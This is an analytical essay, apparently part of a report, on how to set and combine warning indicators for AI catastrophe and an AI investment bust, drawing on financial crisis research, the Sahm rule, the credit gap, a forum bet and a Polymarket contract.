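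Governments could also require AI developers to carry liability cover. Suppose the company in the earlier example had to buy $400 billion of cover at a premium equal to the expected loss, 1% of that, or $4 billion. The expected value of its shares would be 0.99 × ($105 billion − $4 billion) = $99.99 billion, slightly less than without the project. So cover for only 4% of the harm would be enough to turn shareholders against the project. But no insurer could pay a $400 billion claim. The United States has faced a similar problem with nuclear power. A 1957 law made operators carry cover but also capped their liability.

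With reciprocal scoring, nobody has to collect winnings after a catastrophe. Organisers divide forecasters into groups, reward each person for predicting another group's median estimate of the risk, and can pay the winners within weeks. Forecasters who expect the other group to think carefully have a reason to do the same, but they could also win by guessing the conventional view. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. A forecaster could have earned a reward for predicting either figure, though at least one must be far from the truth.

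### Share prices and AI safety news

If investors price AI catastrophe, share or bond prices should move when investors learn something new about the risk. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study of less serious AI failures, in which Tianqi Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. This suggests that investors pay attention to failures that may cost a company money. Shen could not test news about AI safety failures, and there does not seem to be a published event study of warnings about AI catastrophe.

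A single date cannot fill this gap. Chip shares rose 14% on 23 November 2026 because Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, so a warning published that day would have seemed to raise them. On quieter days, the likely effect of a warning would still be too small to see. If a warning convinced investors that the chance of extinction was one percentage point higher, share prices should fall by about 1%. If daily changes in AI shares have a standard deviation of 3%, that fall would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Averaging over 36 separate warnings would reduce the standard error to 3% / √36 = 0.5%, which is just small enough to detect the effect. Andrews and Farboodi combined 30 model releases for the same reason.

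Even a large fall in prices would not prove that investors had judged a warning correctly. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* points out that event studies can identify unusual price changes but not whether they are rational. In September 2008, shares of United Airlines' parent company fell by as much as 76% within minutes because an old article about the airline's 2002 bankruptcy had resurfaced online and readers thought it was new.

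A flat price is also hard to interpret, because investors may have ignored the warning or already expected it. Safety news can even push AI shares up if it shows that the technology is more capable than people thought. The chip index set its 2026 record in June, the same month the US government made Anthropic suspend access to Claude Fable 5. Investors may have dismissed the danger, or reasoned that a model powerful enough to worry the government would also be very profitable. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need many warnings, including some that revealed a new danger but no new ability.

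## Where to set the alarm level for an indicator

Even an indicator that tracks the right risk gives no warning until someone decides which readings are bad enough to act on. Lowering this threshold catches more disasters but produces more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how often disasters have followed each reading in the past, and on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed disaster.

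### Round numbers and percentiles

The simplest method is to pick a round number. Economists often worry when a country's foreign-currency reserves would pay for less than three months of imports, a warning level that *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) cites as common practice. The 40% fall that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash is another round number. Round numbers are easy to remember, but there is rarely evidence that the danger jumps at those levels.

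A percentile compares a reading with the indicator's own history, so one rule can cover countries or companies with very different normal levels. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) gives an example from currency crises. When the alarm was set at the worst 10% of reserve losses in each country's history, the threshold was a loss of 9.2% for Thailand, 22.2% for Korea and 49.5% for Mexico. A 25% loss would have set off the alarm in Thailand and Korea but not in Mexico.

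The drawback is that a percentile fixes the number of alarms in advance. The worst 10% of months in a 20-year history is always 24 months, even if nothing went wrong in any of them.

### The signals approach

In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, from the late 1990s, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed choosing each threshold by its past record. They followed monthly indicators such as exports, reserves and share prices, and treated an extreme reading as an alarm that a currency crisis might come within 24 months. For any threshold, each past month falls into one of four groups, depending on whether there was an alarm and whether a crisis followed.

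Suppose an analyst has 200 months of data on an indicator, and a crash followed 10 of those months within the chosen period. The analyst is considering two thresholds, of which level B is the stricter:

| Months | Level A | Level B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, and a crash followed | 8 | 5 |
| No alarm, but a crash followed (miss) | 2 | 5 |
| Alarm, but no crash followed (false alarm) | 38 | 19 |
| No alarm, and no crash followed | 152 | 171 |

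The noise-to-signal ratio divides the share of quiet months with an alarm by the share of pre-crash months with one:

Level A: (38 / 190) / (8 / 10) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

Level B: (19 / 190) / (5 / 10) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20

Random alarms would give a ratio of about 1, because they would be equally common in both kinds of month. Kaminsky and colleagues calculated the ratio for a range of percentiles and kept the percentile with the lowest ratio, so they would have chosen level B.

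This method tends to favour very strict thresholds. A threshold that flagged only one of ten pre-crash months and no quiet months would have a perfect ratio of zero. When Edison repeated the study, searching thresholds that would flag between 10% and 20% of months, most indicators ended up at 10%, the strictest threshold allowed.

The ratio also counts months instead of crises. In Edison's larger sample, the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices) had the best ratio of any indicator but ranked only 15th by the share of crises it caught. Currencies had stayed overvalued for long periods before some crises, which produced many correct alarms, but many other crises had no alarm beforehand.

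Results for share prices are especially inconsistent. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, found a ratio of 0.46 for currency crises, the second best of 15 monthly indicators. Berg and Pattillo used the same method on a different set of countries and got 1.59, which is worse than random.

Berg and Pattillo also tested the approach on new data. They set the thresholds with data up to April 1995, converted the signals into a probability of crisis, and checked the results against data from May 1995 to the end of 1997, which included the Asian financial crisis. With an alarm at any probability above 25%, they caught 25% of the pre-crisis months, and 63% of the alarms were false. The alarms were still somewhat informative, since a crisis followed 37% of them, compared with 24% of the months without an alarm. Raising the cut-off to 50% left six alarms. Five were correct,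 but they covered only 4% of the pre-crisis months.

### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for every possible threshold. The horizontal axis is the share of quiet months with a false alarm, and the vertical axis is the share of pre-crash months with a correct one. Level B is at (0.10, 0.50) and level A is at (0.20, 0.80). A threshold that no reading reaches is at (0, 0), and one that every reading exceeds is at (1, 1). Random alarms fall on the diagonal between those corners.

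The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen pre-crash month has a worse reading than a randomly chosen quiet month. It is 0.5 for a useless indicator and 1 for a perfect one. Joining the four points above with straight lines gives an area of 0.81.

The area under the curve is useful for comparing indicators because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but for the same reason it can't help anyone choose one. It can also be misleading. In the example, 0.72 of the 0.81 comes from thresholds that produce false alarms in more than a fifth of quiet months, and few people would tolerate most of those thresholds.

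### Weighing false alarms against misses

To choose a threshold, the analyst has to consider costs. Suppose that acting on a warning costs C and avoids a loss of L if the disaster really was coming. If the probability of disaster is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, so the rule is to act if

p > C / L

In the 200-month example, let each alarm count as a loss of 1, whether or not a crash follows, because someone acts on it either way. A missed crash counts as a loss of either 10 or 5.

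| | Level A | Level B | Never acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 46 | 24 | 0 |
| Misses | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 | 66 | 74 | 100 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 5 | 56 | 49 | 50 |

If a miss counts as a loss of 10, level A is better despite its worse noise-to-signal ratio. If a miss counts as a loss of 5, level B is better, but it reduces the total loss by only 1 compared with ignoring the indicator, and using level A is worse than ignoring it.

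The C/L rule explains the change. Moving from level B to level A adds 22 alarms, and a crash follows 3 of them, so the probability of a crash after an extra alarm is about 14%. That justifies acting when C/L is 1/10, but not when it is 1/5. At level B, a crash follows 5 of 24 alarms, or 21%, which is barely above 1/5.

L is only the loss that acting would avoid. If a warning comes after prices have already dropped by half, an investor who sells avoids much less than the full loss. Acting on a late indicator is therefore justified only at a higher probability, even if its alarms are usually correct.

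Central bankers can seldom put a price on a false alarm. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, require only a weight, θ (theta), for how much a policymaker cares about misses relative to false alarms:

loss = θ × (share of pre-crisis periods missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of quiet periods with a false alarm)

usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − loss

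The term min(θ, 1 − θ) is the loss to a policymaker who ignores the indicator. Never raising an alarm misses every event and gives a loss of θ, while a permanent alarm gives a loss of 1 − θ, and a sensible policymaker would choose whichever is smaller.

They tested how well 89 indicators predicted asset-price booms that led to unusually weak economic growth in 18 rich countries. With θ at 0.5, the best indicator was how far private credit across those countries had risen above its trend. It gave a warning in 82% of the quarters in the year and a half before such a boom and a false alarm in 32% of other quarters. The loss was 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.25, half the loss from ignoring the indicator.

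At θ = 0.2, the usefulness of the best indicator was only 0.03, although some noise-to-signal ratios were excellent. Alessi and Detken thought central bankers probably had a θ below 0.5. A central bank can cut interest rates after a bust, but the public would be angry if it ended a boom because of a false alarm.

Cutting interest rates would not repair an AI catastrophe, so a regulator worried about one should choose a much higher θ. But indicators are less useful when θ is high. With θ at 0.8, the best indicator caught 99% of the pre-boom quarters and gave false alarms in 63% of the others. Its usefulness was 0.07, which means that a regulator this worried about a miss would do almost as well by taking precautions all the time.

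The weight θ is also hard to interpret when disasters are rare. In the 200-month example, one more miss raises the share of misses by 10 percentage points, while one more false alarm raises the share of false alarms by about half a point. A θ of 0.5 weights the two shares equally, so it treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Peter Sarlin proposed a formula that takes the rarity of crises into account. Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, replied that its results change too much with small changes in preferences, and recommended keeping the simpler version. Either formula can work, provided the user knows how many false alarms the chosen weight treats as equal to one miss.

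### The Sahm rule for recessions

The economist Claudia Sahm's recession rule is one of the best-known thresholds. *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* compares the average US unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest such average from the previous 12 months. A rise of 0.50 percentage points or more, such as from 4.0% to 4.5%, signals the start of a recession.

Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, explain that 0.5 is the lowest level that gives no false alarms between 1960 and 2022. At that level, the rule also detects all nine recessions in that period, on average about two months after they began. It does much worse on older data, where the reading reached 0.6 in 1959 and 4 in 1934 without a recession. The reading peaked at only 1.5 in the 1990 recession, so no single threshold would avoid the 1934 false alarm and still detect that recession.

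Sahm published the rule in 2019, and it has raised two alarms since. The first came in the pandemic, when unemployment jumped from 3.5% to 14.8% in two months, a rise that was obvious without the rule. The second came in July 2024, when the reading was 0.53 (Sahm, *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*). Sahm had doubts at the time, and Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, quotes the remark that "this time really could be different." No recession followed, and by November 2026 the reading was 0.00 (EconoTimes, *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November*, 2026).

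The July 2024 alarm depended on rounding, because the official calculation uses unemployment rates rounded to one decimal place. Michaillat and Saez used the unrounded rates and got a reading of 0.49, just below the threshold. The unrounded reading rose to 0.54 in August.

They proposed a rule with two levels to avoid such sharp cut-offs. Their indicator also requires job vacancies to fall. Below 0.3 there is no alarm, above 0.8 a recession has certainly started, and in between the probability rises in a straight line. In August 2024 the indicator was at 0.54:

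(0.54 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 48%

The lower level had detected all 15 recessions since 1929 without a false alarm. The upper level was based on data since 1960. Using the full history would have lowered it to 0.6 and raised the probability of recession for the same reading from 48% to 80%, though no recession occurred.

Many rules have a perfect record on past recessions, so such a record is limited evidence that a rule is reliable. Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, built 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancies alone and found 1,028 that could identify every recession from 1929 to 2025 without a false alarm. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) counts 137,457 perfect rules for 1947 to 2021. Rules with the same perfect record may still give different signals about the next recession.

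To choose among the perfect rules, Michaillat tested selection methods on recessions not used in the selection. Picking the rules with the earliest first warnings worked worst. The rule he selected for 1995 to 2022 detected three recessions before the official announcements but, despite the careful selection, gave the same false alarm by signaling a recession during the slowdown of 2023 and 2024.

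### The credit gap for bank capital

Bank regulators use a threshold that moves with a trend. The credit gap is the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to GDP and the long-term trend in that ratio. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, found that it performed best among the indicators they tested for deciding when banks should build up extra capital. Under the Basel III banking rules, the guide is zero extra capital for a gap of up to 2 percentage points and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets for a gap of 10 points or more. Between those levels,

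extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points gives a guide value of 1.25%. If statisticians later revise the gap to 6.2, the guide barely changes, whereas a small revision can switch a single-level alarm on or off. Regulators also use their own judgement and may depart from the guide.

The credit gap has a better record on new data than the Sahm rule. Alessi and Detken set their thresholds using booms up to 2002, then applied them to the boom of 2005 to 2007. The credit gap across their 18 countries gave persistent warnings before the global financial crisis. The equivalent gap for the money supply did not, although it had been one of the best indicators on earlier data, so someone choosing between the two in 2004 might easily have picked the wrong one.

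Giese, Andersen and colleagues found that the credit gap also gave advance warning of past banking trouble in the United Kingdom, but they caution that this does not guarantee future success. *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?* compares several versions of the gap using data from 41 economies between 1970 and 2017, and finds that the best alternative is only slightly better. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, defend the gap but accept that many criticisms have merit. The gap is measured against a trend that needs about ten years of data to become stable, and few data series on the AI industry are that long.

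### Too few AI disasters to learn from

Kaminsky and colleagues had 72 currency crises to study, and Michaillat had 15 recessions. AI research went through funding slumps in the 1970s and 1980s, but it was then a small field with little effect on the stock market. It is too early to tell whether the fall in chip shares in 2026 is the start of the first large AI bust. Alessi and Detken could not choose thresholds strictly in real time because each country needed at least one earlier costly boom to learn from. AI analysts have the same problem because the industry as a whole has no earlier large bust to learn from.

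Even a perfect record on a few events leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose that a rule catches each event with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all n events is r^n. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest value of r that is reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

- Nine events: r = 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 72%
- Two events: r = 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 22%

A rule that caught the only two AI busts on record might therefore miss most later ones. Monthly data do not solve this problem, because ten pre-crash months may all come before the same crash and so provide evidence about only one event.

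Choosing a rule after seeing the data makes the problem worse. If 1,000 useless rules each tossed a coin to decide whether to raise an alarm in each of two busts and four quiet periods, each rule would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right, and about 16 would have a perfect record by luck. An analyst who published only the best rule would seem to have found an excellent warning sign.

People can do the same thing with a single indicator by adjusting the threshold. Anyone setting an alarm level for chip shares today knows that the shares' drawdown briefly passed 40% in November 2026. A pessimist can therefore choose 35% and point to an alarm, while an optimist can choose 45% and say that there has never been one. The level is a test only if the analyst publishes it beforehand, along with the index, the data frequency and the deadline.

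*Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* finds that thresholds fitted to past crises tend to shift as new data arrive and do worse on new data than on old. One remedy it considers is to set the threshold in advance from costs alone, as in the C/L rule. This suits an indicator that is already a probability. If acting costs a tenth of the loss it would avoid, the threshold is a probability of 10%.

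The price of a prediction-market contract on a disaster already gives extra weight to outcomes in which people are poor. If L is in dollars, the analyst can therefore compare the price directly with C/L. But if the analyst has increased L to reflect how badly people would need the money, using the market price would count their hardship twice.

For an AI catastrophe, the rule gives a threshold too low for existing indicators to detect. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. Then C/L is 0.1%, and it would be even lower for human extinction. In the interest-rate equation, a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% adds only 10 basis points to real yields, about as much as yields moved around the typical closed-model release in Björkegren's study. The case for such a measure therefore has to rest on direct evidence about AI systems, such as safety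 tests, rather than on a market price reaching an alarm level.

### The Remmelt-Marcus bet

Thresholds for an AI investment bust can also go out of date quickly, as happened with a bet between two members of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. About a year and a half before the end of 2026, Remmelt and Marcus bet on whether the AI market would crash by then. Remmelt would pay $5,000 if it did not, and Marcus would pay $25,000 if it did. They defined a crash as at least two of the following:

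- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

The odds are fair if the probability of a crash is 5 / (5 + 25), or about 17%. Remmelt put it at roughly 25% and Marcus at about 4%, so each expected to make money.

The two bettors sensibly agreed on the levels in advance, chose prominent companies whose revenue they expected to be able to check, and required two signs so that trouble at one company would not decide the bet. Marcus thought the most likely way to lose was a one-off problem such as fraud or internal turmoil.

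However, the revenue levels were soon far too low. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than 40 times its limit for the whole year, and would have had to drop by 99.4% to reach a rate of $400 million a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion would have had to drop by 97% to reach its limit. By December 2026 both companies had earned far more than their limits for the year, so Remmelt could not win even if Nvidia's sales stopped. Meanwhile, chip shares had lost more than a third of their value without bringing the bet any closer to paying out.

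Remmelt's forecast also did not match the terms of the bet. Remmelt expected a crash by 2029, not necessarily by 2026, and thought it would most plausibly affect investment while subscription revenue mostly held up. Remmelt would have lost the bet even if that crash had come in 2026. The result is good evidence that customers kept paying for AI, but very little evidence about whether investors had overpaid.

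### Fixed and relative levels

A relative threshold would have kept up with the companies' growth. For Anthropic, an alarm set at 30% below the previous peak in quarterly revenue would have stood at about $1 billion in the autumn of 2025 and $11.9 billion a year later. Falling to that level would have been a serious setback at either date.

Measuring revenue against its trend is riskier, because very fast growth has to slow eventually. If a company's revenue has grown by 50% a quarter, from $10 billion to $15 billion and then $22.5 billion, the trend points to almost $34 billion next. Revenue of $25 billion would be 26% below trend, so an alarm set at 20% below trend would go off even though revenue had grown by 11% that quarter. This might be a useful warning if the company had borrowed expecting the trend to continue, but otherwise it would probably be a false alarm.

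Relative levels can also miss slow changes. The Sahm rule looks back only 12 months, so if AI raised unemployment by 0.4 percentage points every year for a decade, from 4% to 8%, the reading would stay at about 0.4 and never set off an alarm. The credit gap has a similar weakness, because its trend gradually catches up with a long borrowing boom and makes the boom look normal. For displacement, a fixed level such as 6% unemployment would be a sensible addition. It would not go out of date as quickly as a revenue level, because the unemployment rate is a share of the workforce and does not grow with the economy.

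The same reasoning favours fixed levels for ratios over fixed levels for dollar amounts. An analyst could set an alarm for when an AI company has less than a year of cash left at its current rate of spending. OpenAI has enough for almost three years, which is well above that level. If its spending tripled and it raised no more money, the alarm would go off, even if its cash balance were still large in dollars.

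## Whether several indicators work better than one

A composite indicator combines several indicators into one warning, for example by averaging them or by counting how many have crossed a threshold. It protects against errors caused by a problem with one indicator, such as a scandal at a single company or an inflated revenue figure. It helps much less if the same event moves every indicator, and waiting for several to cross their thresholds can delay the warning.

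### How errors cancel

Suppose n indicators each measure the same risk with some error. The errors have a standard deviation of σ, and any two of them have a correlation of c. The error in the average of the indicators then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(c + (1 − c) / n)

If the indicators' errors are unrelated (c = 0), averaging six indicators cuts the typical error to 41% of σ. If c is 0.5, averaging six cuts it only to 76% of σ, and averaging a thousand cuts it only to 71%. An analyst who already follows six chip companies' share prices would therefore gain almost nothing by adding a seventh. Replacing one of the six with an equally accurate indicator whose errors were unrelated to the others' would cut the error to 67% of σ.

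Chip rents may be an indicator of that kind. According to the Miami Herald, the hourly cost of renting Nvidia's B200 chip fell from $6.11 on 30 May 2026 to $4.22 on 21 June. The chip index set its record the next day. Chip shares then lost a fifth of their value in July, but by mid-August the B200 rented for $6.17, according to Armani's figures. An average of rents and share prices would have looked weaker than shares alone in June and stronger in August. But this is only one episode, and the fall in rents may have been an early sign of the fall in shares.

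### The "AI bubble burst" contract

On 19 November 2025 Polymarket opened a contract that works as a composite indicator of an AI investment bust. The rules of Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* define an industry downturn as at least three of six events:

- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their record.
- SOXX, a fund that holds American-listed chip shares, closes 40% below its record.
- OpenAI or Anthropic goes bankrupt.
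- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip stays at or below $1.00 an hour for five days in a row.
- Shares in at least one of five hardware suppliers (TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista and Super Micro) close 50% below their record.

The design has advantages over a single drawdown. Fraud at one supplier could not trigger a payout by itself, and the list covers solvency and chip rental prices as well as share prices. Polymarket also published the levels in advance.

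However, some of the conditions are poor signs of a bust. A sale of OpenAI would count whether it was struggling and sold itself cheaply to avoid bankruptcy, or was successful and a rival paid a very high price for it. Rent for the H100, a chip from 2022, could keep falling just because newer chips do the same work for less. Three of the six conditions are falls in chip stocks, and those three are enough to trigger a payout even if AI companies are still raising money easily.

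The timing rule is unclear too. The three events must happen "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe." This could mean the last 90 days before the deadline, a period that began on 2 October 2026. Henrikh (2026), in *Is AI a bubble?*, takes it to mean any single 90-day window. If all three events had happened in July, the contract would pay on Henrikh's reading but not on the other.

### The effect of a common cause

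Suppose each of the six conditions has a 15% chance of being true by the deadline, and ignore the 90-day rule. If the conditions are independent, the chance of three or more is one minus the chances of none, exactly one and exactly two:

1 − 0.85⁶ − 6 × 0.15 × 0.85⁵ − 15 × 0.15² × 0.85⁴ ≈ 4.7%

But an investment bust would make all six more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a bust. Each condition has a 60% chance of coming true in a bust and a 3.75% chance otherwise, so its overall chance is still 15%:

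0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.0375 = 0.15

Given a bust, the chance of at least three conditions is 82.1%. Without one it is about 0.1%. The overall chance is

0.20 × 0.821 + 0.80 × 0.001 ≈ 16.5%

A trader who estimated the probability of each condition correctly but treated the conditions as independent would value the contract at less than a third of its worth.

The common cause is also what makes a composite useful, because the bust is what the analyst wants to detect. With the same assumptions, the table compares different rules for raising an alarm:

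| Rule | Chance of an alarm in a bust | Chance of an alarm without a bust | Chance of a bust, given an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition chosen in advance | 60% | 3.75% | 80% |
| Any one of the six | 99.6% | 20.5% | 55% |
| Any two of the six | 95.9% | 1.9% | 93% |
| Any three of the six | 82.1% | 0.1% | 99.5% |

Requiring any two conditions catches more busts than requiring one condition chosen in advance, and it produces fewer false alarms. Adjusting the threshold on a single indicator usually can't do both, so this is a good argument for composites.

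It depends on the assumption that only a bust can move the conditions together. Chip shares may also fall together because of new tariffs, a jump in interest rates or a scandal at Nvidia. Suppose that, without a bust, there is a 10% chance of such a scare, and that each of the three share-price conditions has a 60% chance of being met during one. The false-alarm rate for the three-condition rule then rises from 0.1% to 2.7%. The rule is still informative, but most of its false alarms come from scares that have little to do with whether AI can pay for itself.

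### The conditions in November 2026

When the contract opened, shares of Super Micro, which builds servers for AI chips, had already fallen far enough to meet its threshold. They peaked at about $119 in March 2024 and traded in the mid-$30s in November 2025, roughly 70% lower. This earlier fall counts if the rule only requires the price to still be below the threshold, but not if it requires a new drop within the 90 days.

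If it counts, the contract needs only two of the other five conditions to pay out. If each has an independent 15% chance, the probability of a payout rises from 4.7% to 16.5%, which happens to match the figure in the common-cause example. Adding the common cause as well raises it to about 19%. Including one volatile company in the list may therefore matter as much as all the links between the other conditions.

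SOXX probably crossed its line on 20 November 2026, when the chip index closed about 42% below its record. Ehsan reports that SOXX rose 13.63% on 23 November and then fell 8.27% to $128.62 the next day, so its close on 20 November was about

$128.62 / (1.1363 × 0.9173) ≈ $123.40

That was at least 40% below SOXX's record close if the record was $205.67 or higher. The record would have been about $215 if the fund had moved exactly in line with the chip index since June. But SOXX weights companies differently from the index, so it could easily have fallen three percentage points less, which would put the drop just under 40%.

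Nvidia may have crossed its line the same day. Its shares lost 25.5% over November as a whole, even though they were up about 34% at midday on 23 November, when Jensen Huang returned as chief executive. They fell 5.86% on 24 November. If the midday gain lasted until the close and the price was flat for the rest of the month, the close on 20 November as a share of the end-October price was

0.745 / (1.34 × 0.9414) ≈ 0.59

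On those assumptions, if Nvidia ended October at least 15% below its record, it was at least 50% below that record on 20 November. An October close that low is plausible, since the shares had dropped that month and were 26% below their record at the low on 5 November. The estimate is rough, but the condition was at least close to being met.

The other three conditions were far from being met. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was bankrupt, and OpenAI was still independent. An H100 rental price of $1.00 would suggest a glut of computing power, but Anthropic's filing suggested that there was none.

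The contract may therefore have met its terms on 20 November, or failed to meet them only because of a disputed rule. The three conditions that brought it that close all measure the price of chip shares. Much of that week's fall followed Huang's departure and reversed on the next trading day, and Anthropic completed its record IPO the same month. A payout would have been correct under the rules but weak evidence that funding for AI had dried up.

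A better version of the contract would treat all the share-price conditions as a single condition and require at least one other sign, such as a fall in AI revenue or a sharp rise in credit spreads. It would not count a sell-off caused by one executive unless the damage spread to customers or lenders.

### The contract's price from May to October

The price fell steadily before the November sell-off. Polymarket showed 24% in mid-May, and CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026) recorded 20.4% on 16 June. Polymarket showed 12% in late August, Henrikh found 10% on 23 September, and 24/7 Wall St. carried Polymarket's figure of 6% on 10 October.

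Traders need not have become more optimistic for this to happen, since a contract with a fixed deadline normally loses value as the time left runs out. If the price is p with T days to go, and the daily risk never changes, the price with t days to go should be

1 − (1 − p)^(t / T)

The table starts from 24% with 230 days left and shows what the price would have been if nothing but the calendar had changed:

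| Date in 2026 | Days left | Actual price | Price with an unchanged daily risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | 230 | 24% | 24% |
| 16 June | 198 | 20.4% | 21% |
| Late August | about 125 | 12% | 14% |
| 23 September | 99 | 10% | 11% |
| 10 October | 82 | 6% | 9% |

The price fell mostly because less time remained before the contract's deadline. Only the October price was clearly lower than expected, and only by three cents in a thin market. CryptoSlate counted 235 traders in June, with about $85,000 staked on open positions and $15,000 available for trading. At one point, Accrue's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026) showed a highest bid of 20.3 cents and a lowest asking price of 24.7 cents. The contract's total trading volume was over $2.3 million by late August, but less than $100,000 of that had come since mid-May, a period in which chip shares rose to a record and then fell sharply.

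Henrikh also compares the year-end contract with one that runs until 30 June 2027, which stood at 21% on the same day in September. Henrikh concludes that traders expected a bust, but "not yet." The prices don't support this. The longer contract had 280 days left, almost three times as many as the shorter one. Given no bust by the end of 2026, the chance of one in the next six months was

(0.21 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 12%

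This is about 2% a month over six months, compared with about 3% a month for the rest of 2026. If anything, traders thought the danger was more immediate.

Henrikh is more convincing about what the contract measures. It pays out only if much of the industry collapses, so a low price does not mean that traders thought AI shares were fairly valued. Shares could lose a third of their value and stay there for years without triggering a payout. Henrikh also found that other websites quoted figures from 14% to 34% for the same contract in one week, so a figure without a date and a link to the market is not very useful.

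The price gave little warning of the autumn falls. Events with a 6% chance sometimes happen, so a near miss in November would not prove that traders were wrong in October. But they may have overlooked risks to chip shares. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop* that Polymarket's traders had correctly predicted the direction of Nvidia's shares nearly 79% of the time across hundreds of markets, but badly misjudged October.

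### How long a composite takes to respond

Suppose that in a bust all six conditions eventually come true, each at a random time within 12 months and independently of the others. The average wait for the k-th of n conditions is 12 × k / (n + 1) months:

- Any one of six: 1.7 months
- Any three of six: 5.1 months
- All six: 10.3 months

A single condition chosen in advance would take six months on average to be met, so a three-condition rule is slightly faster than that, but more than three months slower than one that triggers at the earliest sign.

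In practice, some conditions are likely to be met before others. Share prices can fall within days of bad news, while a company with as much cash as OpenAI can survive for years, so a rule that required its bankruptcy could confirm a bust long after most of the damage. Requiring evidence from outside the stock market prevents false alarms like the one that Huang's departure might have caused, but it also delays correct alarms.

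One compromise is to respond in stages. A bank that lends to data-centre builders might review its loans when one condition is met and stop new lending when three are. The review costs little, so the bank can tolerate more false alarms at that stage.

### A news index with a 97% reading

A composite can give a very different answer if it measures the bubble rather than its collapse. Economists at the University of Cambridge and London Business School built one from 170 years of articles in *The Economist*. As Wilkins (2026) describes in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, they had a language model examine about 796,000 articles. It scored the about 468,000 that discussed financial markets in some depth on several signs of speculation, and three statistical models then combined the scores using different weights.

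The index put the probability of an AI bubble at 97% in September 2026, compared with 94% before the dot-com crash. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that 97% is the highest of a range of estimates. On 23 September, Polymarket's traders put the chance of a burst at 10%. The two numbers are compatible because the index estimates whether a bubble exists, while the contract pays only if it collapses in a particular way by a particular date, and a bubble can keep growing for years.

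Unlike Polymarket's contract, the index has a long record to test. It picked out the dot-com bubble, the American savings and loan crisis and the housing boom before the global financial crisis. The economists also found that financial journalists "cry wolf," publishing many warnings that turn out to be excessive. They therefore compare the intensity of the warnings with its past levels, which is sensible for a source that always contains some warnings.

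There are two reasons to be cautious about the 97%. First, the hundreds of thousands of articles don't express independent opinions, because journalists at one magazine share editors, read the same reports and react to the same prices. Second, the language model may have learned from its training data how earlier booms ended, which could make it better at spotting danger in an article from 1999 than in one from 2026. If so, the index's success on past bubbles overstates how well it works on a boom whose outcome nobody knows yet.

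### Dashboards

A dashboard shows several indicators side by side and often leaves the reader to combine them. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, publishes one with five gauges for the AI boom: investment as a share of the economy, investment compared with AI revenue, revenue growth, share valuations and the quality of funding. Each gauge has green, amber and red zones, based partly on earlier investment booms such as railways and telecoms.

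This format lets readers see which part of the boom is under strain. A single score of 60 out of 100 could mean that everything was slightly worrying or that funding was in serious trouble and the rest was fine. But the gauges overlap. AI revenue affects two of them, so an overstated revenue figure would make both look healthier. AI investment also affects two. Counting red gauges as separate evidence would repeat the mistake of treating Polymarket's conditions as independent.

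The bet between Remmelt and Marcus has the same weakness as Polymarket's rule. Each has several conditions but relies mainly on one kind of evidence. All three of the bet's conditions measure revenue from AI, and half of Polymarket's measure chip shares.

A dashboard should also report different risks separately, because a capable new model can make a bust less likely and displacement more likely. A single "AI risk" score that averaged a falling bust indicator with a rising displacement indicator might not change, because the averaging would cancel real changes in risk rather than errors.

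### Central banks

The European Central Bank publishes a formal composite for the whole financial system, the Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress. It combines 15 measures from five areas: money markets, bonds, shares, financial firms and exchange rates. Its unusual feature is that it gives more weight to stress that occurs in several areas at once. In a simplified version with two equally weighted areas, each with a stress level s between 0 and 1 and a correlation of c, the index is

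(s/2)² + (s/2)² + 2c(s/2)² = s²(1 + c) / 2

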